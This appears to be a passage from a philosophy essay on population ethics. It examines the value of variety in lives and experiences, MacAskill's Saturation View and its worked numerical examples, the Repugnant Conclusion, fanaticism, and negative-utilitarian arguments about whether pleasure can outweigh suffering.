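| Time 2 | Y | Y | Z | Y | Y | Y |
| Time 3 | Z | Y | Z | Z | Z | Z |

Each experience occurs three times in both worlds. If X, Y and Z are each 6 apart from each other, the diversity of experiences is 12 in both. But the diversity of lives is 0 in Right World, because all three people live the same life, while in Left World no two lives are alike.

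To measure the diversity of lives in Left World, we need a distance between lives. Livermore suggests symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the share of two lives that each experience takes up. It won't work here, because it becomes infinite when one life contains an experience that the other lacks, and Betty never has Z. We can instead count how many of one person's experiences we would have to change to match the other person's collection. Abe is then 1 away from Betty and 1 away from Caleb, and Betty and Caleb are 2 apart. By Weitzman's definition, the diversity of lives in Left World is 2 + 1 = 3.

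Livermore prefers to count lives. He says an experience is hard to separate from what comes before and after it, whereas the boundary between two people's experiences is clear. He admits that we could also compare towns, since Abe, Betty and Caleb could be town names.

However, counting lives has the odd consequence that a planner who wanted diverse lives would have a reason to keep people in narrow ones. Suppose Abe has only X, Betty only Y and Caleb only Z. Their lives are 3 apart from one another, so the diversity of lives rises to 6, although each person now has the same experience three times. Livermore does say that Right World seems better for its people if change or richness is good for a person. If Bramble is right and every new pleasure is worth 10, the three people get a total of 90 in Right World, 70 in Left World and 30 in the world of narrow lives.

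Counting experiences seems better in principle than counting lives. We might want to count lives because hearing a song at the end of a hard year isn't like hearing it every day, but counting experiences can capture that difference too. If Abe's Z feels different from Caleb's second Z because of what came before it, they are different experiences and we should count them separately. If they feel exactly the same, it is hard to see why it matters who has them. Lives may still be the more practical unit, since nobody knows how to divide a life into single experiences.

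### Rarity and equal concern

If unusual experiences make the world better, the people who have them may seem to matter more. Livermore tests this with a case he calls Lifesaving Medicine. A dose of medicine can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform group. On his view, we have a reason to save the small group.

Livermore asks whether people would agree to such a rule if they didn't yet know which group they would belong to. They might well agree to help whoever turned out to be badly off, as insurance. But they seem to have little reason to insure against having rare experiences, since people who have them may be rich and powerful. If those people are poor or face discrimination, that is already a reason to help them. Livermore concludes that the insurance argument doesn't justify favouring the small group.

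He replies that variety is only one consideration. He suggests that equal respect may be important enough that we should ignore variety when deciding who gets the medicine. But variety might take priority when doctors have to allocate a scarce fertility treatment, because that choice has a milder effect on people who already exist and a large effect on who comes into existence.

Even if variety counted for little, it could do more than break ties. Suppose saving a life is worth 50 and preserving the rare culture's experiences is worth another 300. If the doctors can save 100 members of the small group or 105 of the large one, the totals are 5,300 and 5,250, so they should save the small group and let five more people die for the sake of variety. To avoid this, Livermore needs equal respect to exclude variety from such decisions altogether, not just to outweigh it when the numbers are equal.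 Such a rule is defensible, but heteric welfarism is a view about which worlds are better, so the rule has to come from outside it.

The rule would also cover at least part of the fertility case, because a couple from the large culture may want a child just as much as a couple from the small one. The case for deciding by variety is strongest when no existing people are competing for anything, as when the society in Copied Colonies chooses which embryos to send.

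## The Saturation View

Livermore leaves open how much welfare we should give up for how much variety. MacAskill's Saturation View settles this by combining the two in a single number. He offers the view as a candidate for what Parfit called Theory X, a way of ranking populations that avoids a set of notorious conclusions without leading to others just as bad. Details may change, since the Forethought draft dates from April 2026 and the academic paper he and Tarsney plan to write had apparently not appeared by early October.

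### Why the usual theories prefer copies

Almost every prominent theory about the value of populations includes two principles:

- Pareto: if the same people exist in two worlds, and in one of them somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, that world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose that a world called Variety contains a fisherman with a welfare of 90, a surgeon with 95 and a cellist with 100. Homogeneity contains three exact copies of the cellist, each with 100. The Forethought draft shows that the two principles favour the copies:

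1. Raise the fisherman and the surgeon to 100 without making their lives any more alike. By Pareto, the resulting world, Variety*, is better than Variety.
2. Variety* and Homogeneity both contain three people at 100. By Anonymity, they are equally good.
3. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

The argument doesn't add up anyone's welfare, so rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid its conclusion. Anyone who prefers Variety has to give up one of the principles. MacAskill restricts both principles to comparisons in which the types of lives or experiences stay the same. Step 1 still works under this restriction because the fisherman remains a fisherman, but Step 2 fails because Homogeneity has no fisherman or surgeon.

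A reader of Forethought's summary doubted that the copies could be so well off. If everyone is a copy of the cellist, the friends she seems to have don't exist, just as on Nozick's machine. On a preference theory or an objective list theory, that makes each copy worse off than the original. The point is fair, but it only shows that we should copy larger units. Livermore's identical colonies contain real friends and families, and the same argument supports copying the best colony. Another reader, commenting on MacAskill's replies for Forethought, finds endless copies of an improved Earth much less troubling than endless copies of one person. Someone who agrees may have been objecting to isolation rather than repetition.

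MacAskill also compares experiences with other goods. Michelangelo's *David* seems to be worth more than any replica, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. These comparisons are suggestive, but we may admire the original *David* because Michelangelo had to invent it. That reason would not apply to an experience like the pleasure of a warm bath, which nobody has to invent.

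### Lighting up the map

MacAskill pictures the possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, with a small lamp above each one. An experience sends current to the lamp above its own point and to the lamps nearby. More current makes a lamp brighter, but by less and less, and no lamp can exceed a certain brightness. The view uses four notions:

- An experience's type is everything about its character except how good it is for the person who has it. Lives or satisfied preferences could have types too, but MacAskill leans towards counting experiences and similar events.
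- The distance between two types is how unlike they are.
- The intensity at a point is the welfare of the experiences at or near it, added up.
- The illumination at a point is what that intensity contributes to the value of the world, after allowing for diminishing returns.

The value of a world is the total illumination from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

The draft illustrates this with a grid of nine cells, one for each type. The eight outer cells are for experiences with a welfare of at least 0.01, or at most −0.01. Each of these experiences divides its welfare equally among its own cell and every cell touching that cell, including diagonally. The grey cell in the centre is for experiences with welfare closer to zero, which affect only that cell. If the intensity in a cell is x, its illumination is x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75,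 and illumination is always below 1.

Suppose there are two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with 6 and a turquoise one with −4. Put red in the top left corner, purple next to it in the middle of the top row, and turquoise in another corner. A corner type reaches four cells, so the red experiences add 8/4 = 2 to each. Purple is on an edge and reaches six cells, so it adds 6/6 = 1 to each. The positive intensities are:

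| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Centre | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive illumination is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The turquoise experience puts a negative intensity of 1 in each of four cells, which gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. The value of this world is therefore 4 − 2 = 2.

Copies of a single type can reach six cells at most, so their value stays below 6 however many there are. A world with more variety can reach all nine cells and approach a value of 9. For example, 600 units of welfare in one edge type give six cells an intensity of 100 each, for a value of about 5.9. If we put 240 units in each of two types on opposite edges, the value is about 8.8, although total welfare is only 480.

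In this example, two types are enough to reach the whole grid, even though a world with only two types has little variety. MacAskill says a realistic version would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each experience reaching only a tiny part of the map.

The Forethought appendix replaces the grid with a continuous space. An experience now contributes its full welfare at its own type and less at types further away, until it contributes nothing. Its reach may grow with its welfare. If I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the positive and negative intensities at a point s, the value of a world w is:

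V(w) = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

Here φ is the function that turns intensity into illumination, and μ measures the size of each region. C(s) sets how much value is available around s when that area is fully lit, and the total of C over the whole map must be finite. The appendix also requires that no single type can light up nearly all of the available value, however many copies of it there are.

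### Excellent lives and barely good ones

The total view implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel states it as the claim that for any number of excellent lives, there is some number of lives barely worth living whose existence would be better. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of two trillion, so on the total view theirs is the better world. In Nebel's example, the lives barely worth living are those of a vast number of oysters or newborn infants, whose short lives contain only mild pleasures.

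Part of what people dislike about this conclusion may be the sameness they imagine. Parfit described a world where people listen to Muzak and eat potatoes, and the philosopher David Heyd asked what was good about a world "swarming" with such people. Livermore points out that a swarm suggests a lack of individuality, which the argument never mentions. To separate sameness from low welfare, he starts with Small World, where a hundred thousand people have extremely fulfilling and varied lives, and compares it with four others:

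- Big World has many more people. Their lives are barely worth living, but just as varied.
- Big Boring World has still more people at that level and less variety.
- Small Wild World has a hundred thousand people whose lives are barely worth living but extraordinarily varied.
- Larger Wild World has lives like those, but enough people to allow even more variety.

Livermore doubts that it would be repugnant to prefer Big World to Small World. People in Big World have more setbacks and fewer happy moments than people in Small World, but each is just as much an individual. He thinks Small Wild World may be impossible, because a population that small can't be varied enough to make up for the welfare it loses. He leaves open whether Larger Wild World could be better than Small World.

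Many people will still find Big World much worse, because a life with only slightly more good than bad is a poor one, however distinctive it is. But the comparison shows that our reaction to Parfit's world is weaker evidence about low welfare than it seems. It also raises a problem for MacAskill, who can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by denying that barely good experiences could be as varied as excellent ones.

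### The Mere Addition Paradox

We can reach the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming the total view. Let A be a world of ten people with a welfare of 100. In A+, the same ten people have 101, and there are also ten thousand others with 1. In Z, all 10,010 people have 1.2. The argument has three steps:

1. A+ is at least as good as A, because everyone in A is better off and the additional people have lives worth living.
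2. Z is better than A+, because its average welfare is higher (1.2 instead of 1.1) and it is perfectly equal.
3. So Z is better than A.

Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, sets out the paradox as four claims that can't all be true: the two principles behind the first two steps, the assumption that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, and the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit later suggested that when two populations differ in quality, one may be neither exactly better than, worse than, nor equal to the other. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, explains that Parfit meant this to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while keeping comparisons consistent, but argues that it faces two objections.

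MacAskill rejects step 2. He accepts that greater equality and a higher average make a world better, but only if the same people have lives or experiences of the same types as before. On the nine-cell grid, the outer types never have a welfare between −0.01 and 0.01. If everyone's welfare fell to 0.001, the outer types would disappear, so his restricted principle would not apply. A large population at 0.001 would occupy only the centre cell and have a value below 1, whereas a large and varied population of excellent lives can approach 9.

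The nine-cell version violates this restricted principle, although the Forethought draft claims that it satisfies it. Suppose a million people at one corner each have a welfare of 1, and one person at the opposite corner has 12. The million bring their four cells close to the maximum, for a value of about 4. The other person adds an intensity of 3 to each of the three remaining cells in her reach, for another 2.25. Now give everyone a welfare of 1.1 instead. Nobody's type changes, the total rises from 1,000,012 to about 1,100,001, and the distribution is perfectly equal. The million's cells were already near the maximum, so their gain adds almost nothing, while the single person's contribution falls from 2.25 to about 0.65. The world's value therefore falls from about 6.25 to about 4.65.

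The view still blocks the route to the Repugnant Conclusion, since step 2 fails either way. MacAskill could repair the principle by restricting it to transfers of welfare between experiences of the same type. But he would then have no general principle favouring equality between people whose lives differ, and such a principle is much of what made step 2 attractive.

### How varied can barely good experiences be?

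To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the view needs a condition that MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement: the best possible world made up only of barely good experiences must be worth less than the best possible world made up only of better ones. The nine-cell grid satisfies this condition because it puts all barely good experiences in one cell. If they could occur in every cell, enough of them would fill the whole grid and could be worth more than any finite population of excellent lives, so the Repugnant Conclusion would follow.

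In the discussion of Forethought's summary, Paolo Lammens calls the condition an ad hoc patch. He finds it equally plausible that barely good lives come in more varieties than excellent ones. MacAskill gives two kinds of defence. One is that the map describes which variety is worth having, so our moral judgements can help us draw it. If a world of barely good experiences seems to lack something terribly important, they can't light up the whole map. This position is consistent, but it means we draw the map on the assumption that the Repugnant Conclusion is false, so the theory does not explain why it is false.

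The other defence relies on independent facts about similarity. MacAskill argues that the range of barely positive welfare is tiny compared with the range above it, so it probably contains less variety. But he has also said that welfare is not part of an experience's type, so a narrow range of welfare could contain almost every type, each in a faint form. His better argument is that some experiences, perhaps including creative insight and a sense of the sublime, can't be only just pleasant in the way a bicycle ride can. If many valuable experiences are like this, a world without high welfare would lack them. But nobody has surveyed which experiences have a faint form, and many people have had insights that were only mildly satisfying.

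Even if the condition is true, enough barely good lives can outweigh a small number of excellent ones. A single person at a corner of the grid with a welfare of 1 contributes an intensity of 0.25 to each of four cells, for a value of 0.8. Five thousand people with a welfare of 0.001 give the centre cell an intensity of 5, for a value of about 0.83, so their world is better. Excellent lives are certain to make the better world only if they are numerous and varied enough to be worth more than any number of barely good experiences.

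To deny the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit worded it, MacAskill needs only one population with very good lives that no population with barely good lives, however large, can surpass. But Rocché states the denial for every population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, which is closer to what most people want to say. MacAskill expects ordinary populations to cover only a minute part of the map, so enough barely good lives might well be better than ten billion excellent ones. Whether they would be depends on how much total value barely good experiences can contribute, which he doesn't specify.

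Lives with great joys and great sorrows raise another difficulty. One reader of Forethought's summary noted that such a life can contain every kind of experience and still be barely worth living overall. If we count experiences rather than lives, enough of these lives could be better than a billion marvellous ones. MacAskill accepts this conclusion, which doesn't seem repugnant to him, and is commissioning research on whether other people agree.

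### Tiny chances of vast gains

Suppose we can either guarantee a billion happy lives or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 10²² happy lives, and otherwise create none. On the total view, the gamble is worth 10²² × 10⁻¹² = 10¹⁰ lives on average, ten times the guaranteed number. This is an example of what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that however good the guaranteed outcome is, and however small the chance of winning, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. The total view implies fanaticism only if we rank gambles by their expected value or in some similar way.

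On the Saturation View, no prize can be worth more than the fully lit map. A probability p of winning therefore adds at most p × V_max, where V_max is the value of the full map. If the guaranteed outcome is worth V(B), it beats any gamble between a prize and nothing whenever

p < V(B)/V_max.

On the nine-cell grid, a guaranteed 6 beats any such gamble with less than a two-thirds chance of success.

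The view also answers a persuasive argument for fanaticism. It seems reasonable to accept a 0.1% risk of getting nothing in exchange for ten times as much welfare. But after 50,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything is only about 2 in 10²². With the function x/(x + 1), we can calculate when to stop. If every cell has an intensity of 1, the first three trades are worth taking, and they raise the intensity to 1,000. A fourth would increase the value by only about 0.09%, too little to justify the 0.1% risk, so we can refuse it without ignoring small probabilities.

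In practice, the limit may not restrain us much. If everything humanity now has is worth one trillionth of the full map, a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of nearly filling the map is worth about ten times as much as keeping what we have. The limit stops extreme gambles when a civilisation is already near it, but a small civilisation on a vast map would still have reason to take gambles that are very unlikely to succeed.

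It is also unclear why value should have an upper limit. A reader of the summary asked why it shouldn't grow like a logarithm, ever more slowly but without end. That would still favour variety, but it would bring back both fanaticism and the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill answers that there is only so much of the map to light. But the map's total value is finite only because the appendix requires it to be, and the space of possible experiences might have no limit. So diminishing returns to similar experiences support a preference for variety, but not necessarily an upper limit on value.

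### Variety that benefits nobody

Elliott Thornley, commenting on Forethought's summary, finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better than Variety, because moving to Variety makes somebody's life worse without making anyone else's better. We can tell that person that the universe is now more varied, but nobody benefits from that. Thornley credits Bostrom with a similar thought, that we should judge a utopia by how good it is to live in rather than how interesting it is to look at.

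The complaint about making somebody worse off applies only if the same people would exist either way. If the fisherman would never have been born in Homogeneity, he has lost nothing by not being a copy of the cellist. But nobody gains from the variety either, and many philosophers think this shows that it has no value. *Whole-Life Welfarism* (Bramble 2014) describes the popular view that something is good only if it makes somebody better off in some way.

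MacAskill responds that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world. In his replies for Forethought, he adds that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge apart from their benefits to people. This shows that rejecting Pareto is not eccentric, but it won't persuade anyone who already denies that those things have such value, including hedonists and most other welfarists.

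He also returns to his comparison with a single varied life. Some of its moments could have been better, but we wouldn't take seriously a complaint on behalf of one of them, because the life as a whole is better. He suggests we could similarly treat all beings as parts of one collective person. Thornley would be mistaken if such a person really existed, because variety could benefit her, but variety still benefits nobody if she is only a figure of speech.

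Another critic imagines two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In one world, A has an hour-long foot massage while B eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good, so neither person has a reason to prefer either world. Yet on the Saturation View, the first world is at least slightly better. The critic says we can prefer it only by imagining a spectator who looks into both rooms.

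A supporter might answer that nobody feels the sum of everyone's welfare either, yet utilitarians think it matters. The critic can fairly reply that the sum is at least made up of things somebody feels. The case of Nozick's deceived husband suggests that a fact can matter without being felt, but the deception makes his own life worse, whereas the massage makes nobody's life better. Supporters of the Saturation View have to accept that an unfelt relation between strangers can improve the world. The sealed rooms make that hard to believe, while Livermore's identical colonies make it easier, so people's responses may depend on the scale they imagine.

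### Who draws the map?

The view can't rank two actual futures until someone decides how far apart different experiences are and how much value each region of experience can provide. MacAskill chooses these to fit his judgements, so the fit doesn't independently support the view. However, a commenter on MacAskill's replies for Forethought finds some contrivance acceptable if the aim is to express and extend our intuitions.

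Cosmos Institute objects that nobody can draw the map in advance, because people find out which lives are good by trying them. It appeals to Mill, who defended "experiments in living" because people differ in what makes them flourish. This is a good reason not to let a planner use today's map to design the future, but it doesn't show that variety has no value in itself, since the map could be real even if we discover it slowly.

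The fineness of the map causes a separate difficulty. A reader of Forethought's summary imagines one extremely rich life that includes friendship, love, sport, scholarship and art, but not the decades an ascetic spends on a single kind of painting. Copies of this rich life might cover most of what matters on a coarse map. If the map were very fine, every lopsided life would add something, but we would then seem to be collecting permutations.

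If we count experiences, as MacAskill prefers, copies of this life would also cover many regions. His preference therefore weakens his original contrast between Variety and Homogeneity, because identical lives can still contain varied experiences. Repeating a single moment would be much worse than repeating a whole life.

### Inequality

A reader called Vitalik suggested that the view favours inequality. If a billion people have similar, fairly good lives, using a spare unit of resources to create the world's first tycoon might do more good than using it to help all of them a little. MacAskill replies that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's life also becomes different in kind, because welfare is not part of type. He says that inequality is never good when variety is held fixed.

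This isn't generally true. In the case of the million people at one corner, everyone keeps the same type, and the unequal world is still better. It is true if "variety" includes how much welfare each type receives, but then the reply does little to reassure someone who cares about equality, because people with common experiences would still have a weaker claim to help than people with rare ones.

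Another critic of the summary uses the example of an M&M. If nobody has ever tasted anything like one, and infinitely many people have already had lives of perfect bliss, then giving one person the first M&M might be better than giving bliss to infinitely many others whose lives are not worth living. MacAskill could reply that such a faint pleasure fills very little of the map. But if the regions for bliss are completely full, that is still more than further bliss would fill.

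MacAskill counts experiences partly to soften this problem. If we counted whole lives, we would often have to help people with unusual lives before worse-off people with common ones. Counting experiences helps because even an unusual person spends much of the day eating, resting and talking as others do. But the view still favors rare experiences, and someone in ordinary pain could reasonably object to being made to wait just because her relief would feel like everyone else's.

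### Lives in distant places

A theory is separable if people who are unaffected by our choice, and exist whatever we choose, make no difference to which option is better. The total view is separable because those people add the same amount to each option, but the Saturation View is not. On an empty grid, a red experience with a welfare of 8 is worth about 2.7, and an experience at the opposite corner with a welfare of 4 is worth 2, so the red one is better. But if a distant civilisation has already given each of the red experience's four cells an intensity of 100, the red experience adds less than 0.001 and the other one still adds about 1.5. The other experience is then better, even though our choice doesn't affect that civilisation.

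Philosophers have often objected that, on theories that violate separability, we would need to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children. Separability also seems crucial to how we weigh the long-term survival of civilisation against the welfare of people alive now (Tarsney and Thomas 2024).

MacAskill replies that any view that values variety must violate separability, since being varied is a relation between things. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved that, given some technical conditions, the only separable theories are the total view and its close relatives, which subtract a fixed amount for each life. MacAskill also thinks his view violates separability only mildly. If two populations occupy separate parts of the map, we can add their values. And if returns diminish only after an enormous number of similar experiences, the view nearly matches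 the total view in ordinary cases. For example, with the function x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), value stays within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line until halfway to the ceiling. One reader asked whether having an identical twin with a very similar life reduced his moral worth, and on this version of the view it would make almost no difference.

In the discussion of Forethought's summary, Tobias Häberli objects that the Repugnant Conclusion also gets its force from enormous populations, so if such cases count against the total view, they should count against the saturation view too. Enough similar lives elsewhere would make a deep and happy life here worth almost nothing. We probably can't know what distant aliens experience, so we couldn't know how much our actions matter.

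Häberli seems right that MacAskill can't dismiss large numbers only when they are inconvenient. But someone who prefers Variety to Homogeneity already thinks an experience can matter less because of others like it. She may find the remote cases tolerable, particularly if she thinks trillions of exact copies of ancient Egypt would be a good reason to create something else.

### An infinite universe

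The total view gives implausible or undefined results if the universe contains infinitely many people. If they all have a welfare of 1, the total is infinite, and it is no greater if they all have 2. Adding or removing a finite amount of welfare doesn't change the total either, so preventing a famine seems no better than causing one. If infinitely many people are happy and infinitely many are miserable, there is no definite total.

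Some proposed solutions compare how welfare accumulates as we look at larger and larger regions of space. The Forethought draft objects that moving infinitely many happy planets an inch closer together could then make up for adding any finite number of miserable ones. The Saturation View doesn't depend on where people are, and it gives every world a value between fixed limits. It also allows a finite addition to improve some infinite worlds. For example, if there are infinitely many copies of one happy life, adding a few very different happy lives makes things better, because they contain new kinds of experience. The appendix defines worlds as containing only finitely many experiences, so the formal theory still needs to be extended to cover these cases, which looks straightforward.

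The saturation view faces a difficulty if the universe is infinite and varied enough for every possible type of experience to occur infinitely often. Every point on the map has then already reached its limit. A reader of Forethought's summary concludes that murder would make no difference to how good such a world is. Bostrom raised a similar objection to the idea that identical experiences count only once.

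MacAskill admits that we may well live in such a universe. We could accept that a fully lit map can't be improved, or we could measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers and infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive fraction). He leans towards using hyperreals. Even a full region would then always have infinitesimal room left, so another happy life would improve the world by an infinitesimal amount.

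This correctly ranks preventing a murder above allowing it, but it makes the murder almost irrelevant to the value of the world, which is nearly as hard to believe. Someone unsure whether the map is full could base her decisions on the possibility that it isn't, because any ordinary difference in value outweighs an infinitesimal one. She would then help people much as she would in a finite universe, but her reason would depend on the chance that the universe is not infinite and varied.

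## Suffering under each aim

The Saturation View limits how bad a world can be as well as how good, and MacAskill considers its treatment of terrible worlds the strongest argument against it. Hedonists and preference theorists face an older version of the problem, which is whether any amount of good can make up for extreme suffering.

### Can pleasure outweigh pain?

Classical hedonists put pleasure and pain on one scale, so 10 units of pleasure outweigh 9 units of pain, whoever feels them. Their best evidence is that people accept some pain for greater pleasure in their own lives. As the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, people put up with the discomfort of sprinting for a bus to get to the theatre on time.

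Karl Popper disagreed, writing that, morally speaking, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", least of all when one person feels the pain and someone else the pleasure. He thought that suffering appeals directly for help, while nothing similar calls on us to make a happy man happier. Popper later explained that he meant this as a rule of thumb for public policy. Others turned it into a theory, negative utilitarianism, which gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. Ord distinguishes four versions:

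- Absolute: only suffering counts.
- Lexical: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering.
- Lexical threshold: there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh.
- Weak: happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more.

If the inhabitants of a utopia were about to lose nearly all their joy, but none of them would suffer, it wouldn't matter on the absolute version whether we prevented the loss. It would matter on the lexical version, but we should still let the joy go if that would spare one inhabitant from pricking her thumb while smelling a rose, even though the rose gives her more pleasure than the thorn gives her pain.

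Both results are very hard to accept if joy is good for people. Knutsson (2024) denies that there is any positive welfare, and holds that the best possible population is an empty one. He quotes Fehige, who compares a person with no frustrated preferences to a barrel filled to the rim with water. Removing a glass makes the barrel slightly less full, but nothing can make a full barrel fuller. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) explores a family of such views, which treat positive value as relational. A friendship, for example, might be good because of the loneliness it prevents. But the man who came to love string quartets wasn't suffering without them, and he still seems to have gained something.

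Negative utilitarians have a stronger case when the pleasure and the pain belong to different people, since a torture victim gets nothing from a stranger's joy. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 100 each, for a total of one trillion. On the total view, a world with ten billion people in torment at −100 and 2.1 trillion people at 1 would be better, because its total is 1.1 trillion. This is an instance of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Knutsson also cites an objection called Creating Hell to Please the Blissful. On the total view, it would be better to create a billion people at −900 if this raised a trillion others from 99 to 100, since the gain of one trillion exceeds the loss of 900 billion.

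### One tortured life

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a threshold version from premises that many people would accept:

1. Some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives we add to a world, we make it worse overall if we also add enough lives that are only just not worth living.
3. We can rank all populations consistently, and people whom our choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking.
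4. So even one tortured life is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. If a thousand of these were at least as bad as one tortured life, then a million would be at least as bad as a thousand tortured lives, and so on, which would contradict the first premise.
5. So no number of good lives can make up for adding one tortured life. Some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh the good ones, and the tortured life is worse than all of those.

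The future will almost certainly contain at least one terrible life, so the conclusion suggests that it would be better if all life ended now. R. N. Smart raised a similar objection to Popper's formula in 1958. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, and he notes that the threshold might be so extreme that nobody will ever reach it. He adds that a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what we should do.

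Ord's argument against threshold views gives a reason to doubt the first premise. He imagines a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is only finitely many times worse than the one after it, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that somewhere in the series, a barely noticeable difference makes one pain infinitely worse than the next. The series from the novel to the lemonade raised the same problem for Mill's higher pleasures.

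Negative utilitarians who simply add up suffering don't need such a jump, but they have to prefer torture to a large enough number of pinpricks. Johan Gustafsson used such a case against them. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* points out that many lexical versions avoid this objection, but those versions need the jump. Rejecting Mogensen's first premise also means accepting that enough slightly bad lives would be at least as bad as ten billion lives of unbroken agony. This is unwelcome, but it seems easier to accept than the claim that one terrible life outweighs everything good in the future.

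People sometimes support the threshold view with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a room. Some citizens leave when they learn of it, and many readers sympathise with them. Mogensen thinks we react this way because the citizens wrong the child by using it. He doesn't react the same way when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on its misery, even though rescuing the child would still destroy that happiness. The story is therefore weak evidence about how much suffering matters relative to happiness.

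The weak version avoids thresholds, but Ord asks what it means to say that suffering counts for more, since there is no natural unit for comparing suffering with happiness. In a video, Benthamite proposes using the same number of particles to build the happiest possible brain and the most miserable one, and calling the first brain's happiness and the second's suffering one unit each. This makes the claim meaningful, but a classical hedonist could agree that the miserable brain's suffering is twice as intense as the other's happiness, so the proposal doesn't distinguish the weak version from classical hedonism.

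We could instead measure suffering and happiness by how much they affect a person's welfare. Suppose everyone would accept 5 units of suffering to get 10 of happiness. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the result is 10 − 15 = −5, and the world is worse although everyone in it is better off. A negative utilitarian can avoid this by first working out how well each person's life goes overall, and only then giving extra weight to lives below zero. This keeps the more plausible part of Popper's remark, about one person's pain and another's pleasure.

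Surveys haven't settled whether people accept such an asymmetry. MacAskill described a study in which participants judged the creation of happy and unhappy lives symmetrically, but *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* argues that significant asymmetries have popular support.

### Wanting torment to stop

A preference theorist doesn't have to decide how much weight to give pain, because the person in pain has preferences about it. Tomasik considers someone who wouldn't accept one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Taken literally, this preference is infinitely strong and would outweigh everyone else's. Tomasik would count it as extremely strong but finite.

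He still thinks that such preferences push the view towards preventing suffering, because few people say the reverse, that they would accept endless headaches and nausea for one second of bliss. Most people would accept a second of torture for eternal bliss if offered it now. But if the torture were bad enough, they might change their minds during it and want it to stop more than anything else. Suppose a woman's ordinary preferences have strengths between 1 and 10, and her wish for the torment to end has a strength of 10,000. Ending the torment would then do as much good as satisfying at least a thousand of her ordinary preferences.

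People's behaviour supports Tomasik's decision to treat the preference as finite. If the woman drives to a restaurant, she accepts a tiny risk of burning to death in a crash. If that risk is one in ten million and the meal is worth 1 to her, she acts as if such a death were no worse than −10 million. Someone with an infinite preference against such a death would stay at home. She would also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as an outcome ranked between them.

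It is less clear why her preference during the torment should override the ones she has before and after it. A climber with frostbitten hands may beg to be carried down the mountain, but be planning another climb a year later. Tomasik suggests that a person's response during an experience should perhaps count most, because people predict and remember their experiences badly. But someone in agony also struggles to appreciate anything else. If we want the preferences of a person who vividly understands both sides of the exchange, we won't find them either during the agony or outside it. So the view does favour preventing torment, but it doesn't imply that nothing could make up for torment.

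The lean also depends on what people want. Tomasik reports that Ord would accept a day of torture for ten years of happy life. Tomasik would vehemently refuse, but he might let someone else accept if that person had thought about it carefully and perhaps tried some torture first. He also imagines a pig that is in agony while being tortured but wants only to be tortured, and wants it more strongly the longer the torture lasts. Taking its preference at face value would mean torturing it.

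Tomasik replies that what one part of a mind feels may not match what another part chooses. In an artificial mind, for example, the signal from the emotional centre might be reversed before it reaches the centre that controls action. He would mostly care about what the emotional centre felt, which would also let us help the pig. However, this brings the view close to hedonism, and Tomasik warns that authoritarian leaders could abuse this reasoning to override people's stated wishes.

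### New kinds of agony

On the pure exploration view, a civilisation has reason to invent new kinds of mild nausea and, if novelty is valuable enough, new agonies. Livermore considers a person who could have either a good but common life or one made up only of unusual bad experiences. Suppose the good life has a welfare of 50 and adds no variety, while the bad life has a welfare of −50 and adds variety worth 120. The bad life then adds 70 to the value of the world, compared with 50 for the good life. Livermore thinks this violates an anti-sadism constraint, roughly that we shouldn't prefer a world because someone suffers in it.

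He therefore counts variety only among good experiences. This leaves three ways to treat the variety of bad ones:

- Counting it in a world's favour brings back the original problem.
- Counting it against a world treats good and bad experiences symmetrically. If good experiences fill a world more when they are spread over many kinds, perhaps bad experiences fill it less when they are all of one kind.
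- Ignoring it means that an agony is equally bad whether it is common or rare.

Suppose a disaster will give either ten people the same disease or nine people nine different diseases, and each victim will have a welfare of −10. If the variety subtracts a further 20, the total is −110 for the nine victims and −100 for the ten, so we should prefer ten victims to nine. Livermore holds that a larger suffering population is always worse than a smaller one, even if the larger one consists of one life lived many times, so he chooses the third option.

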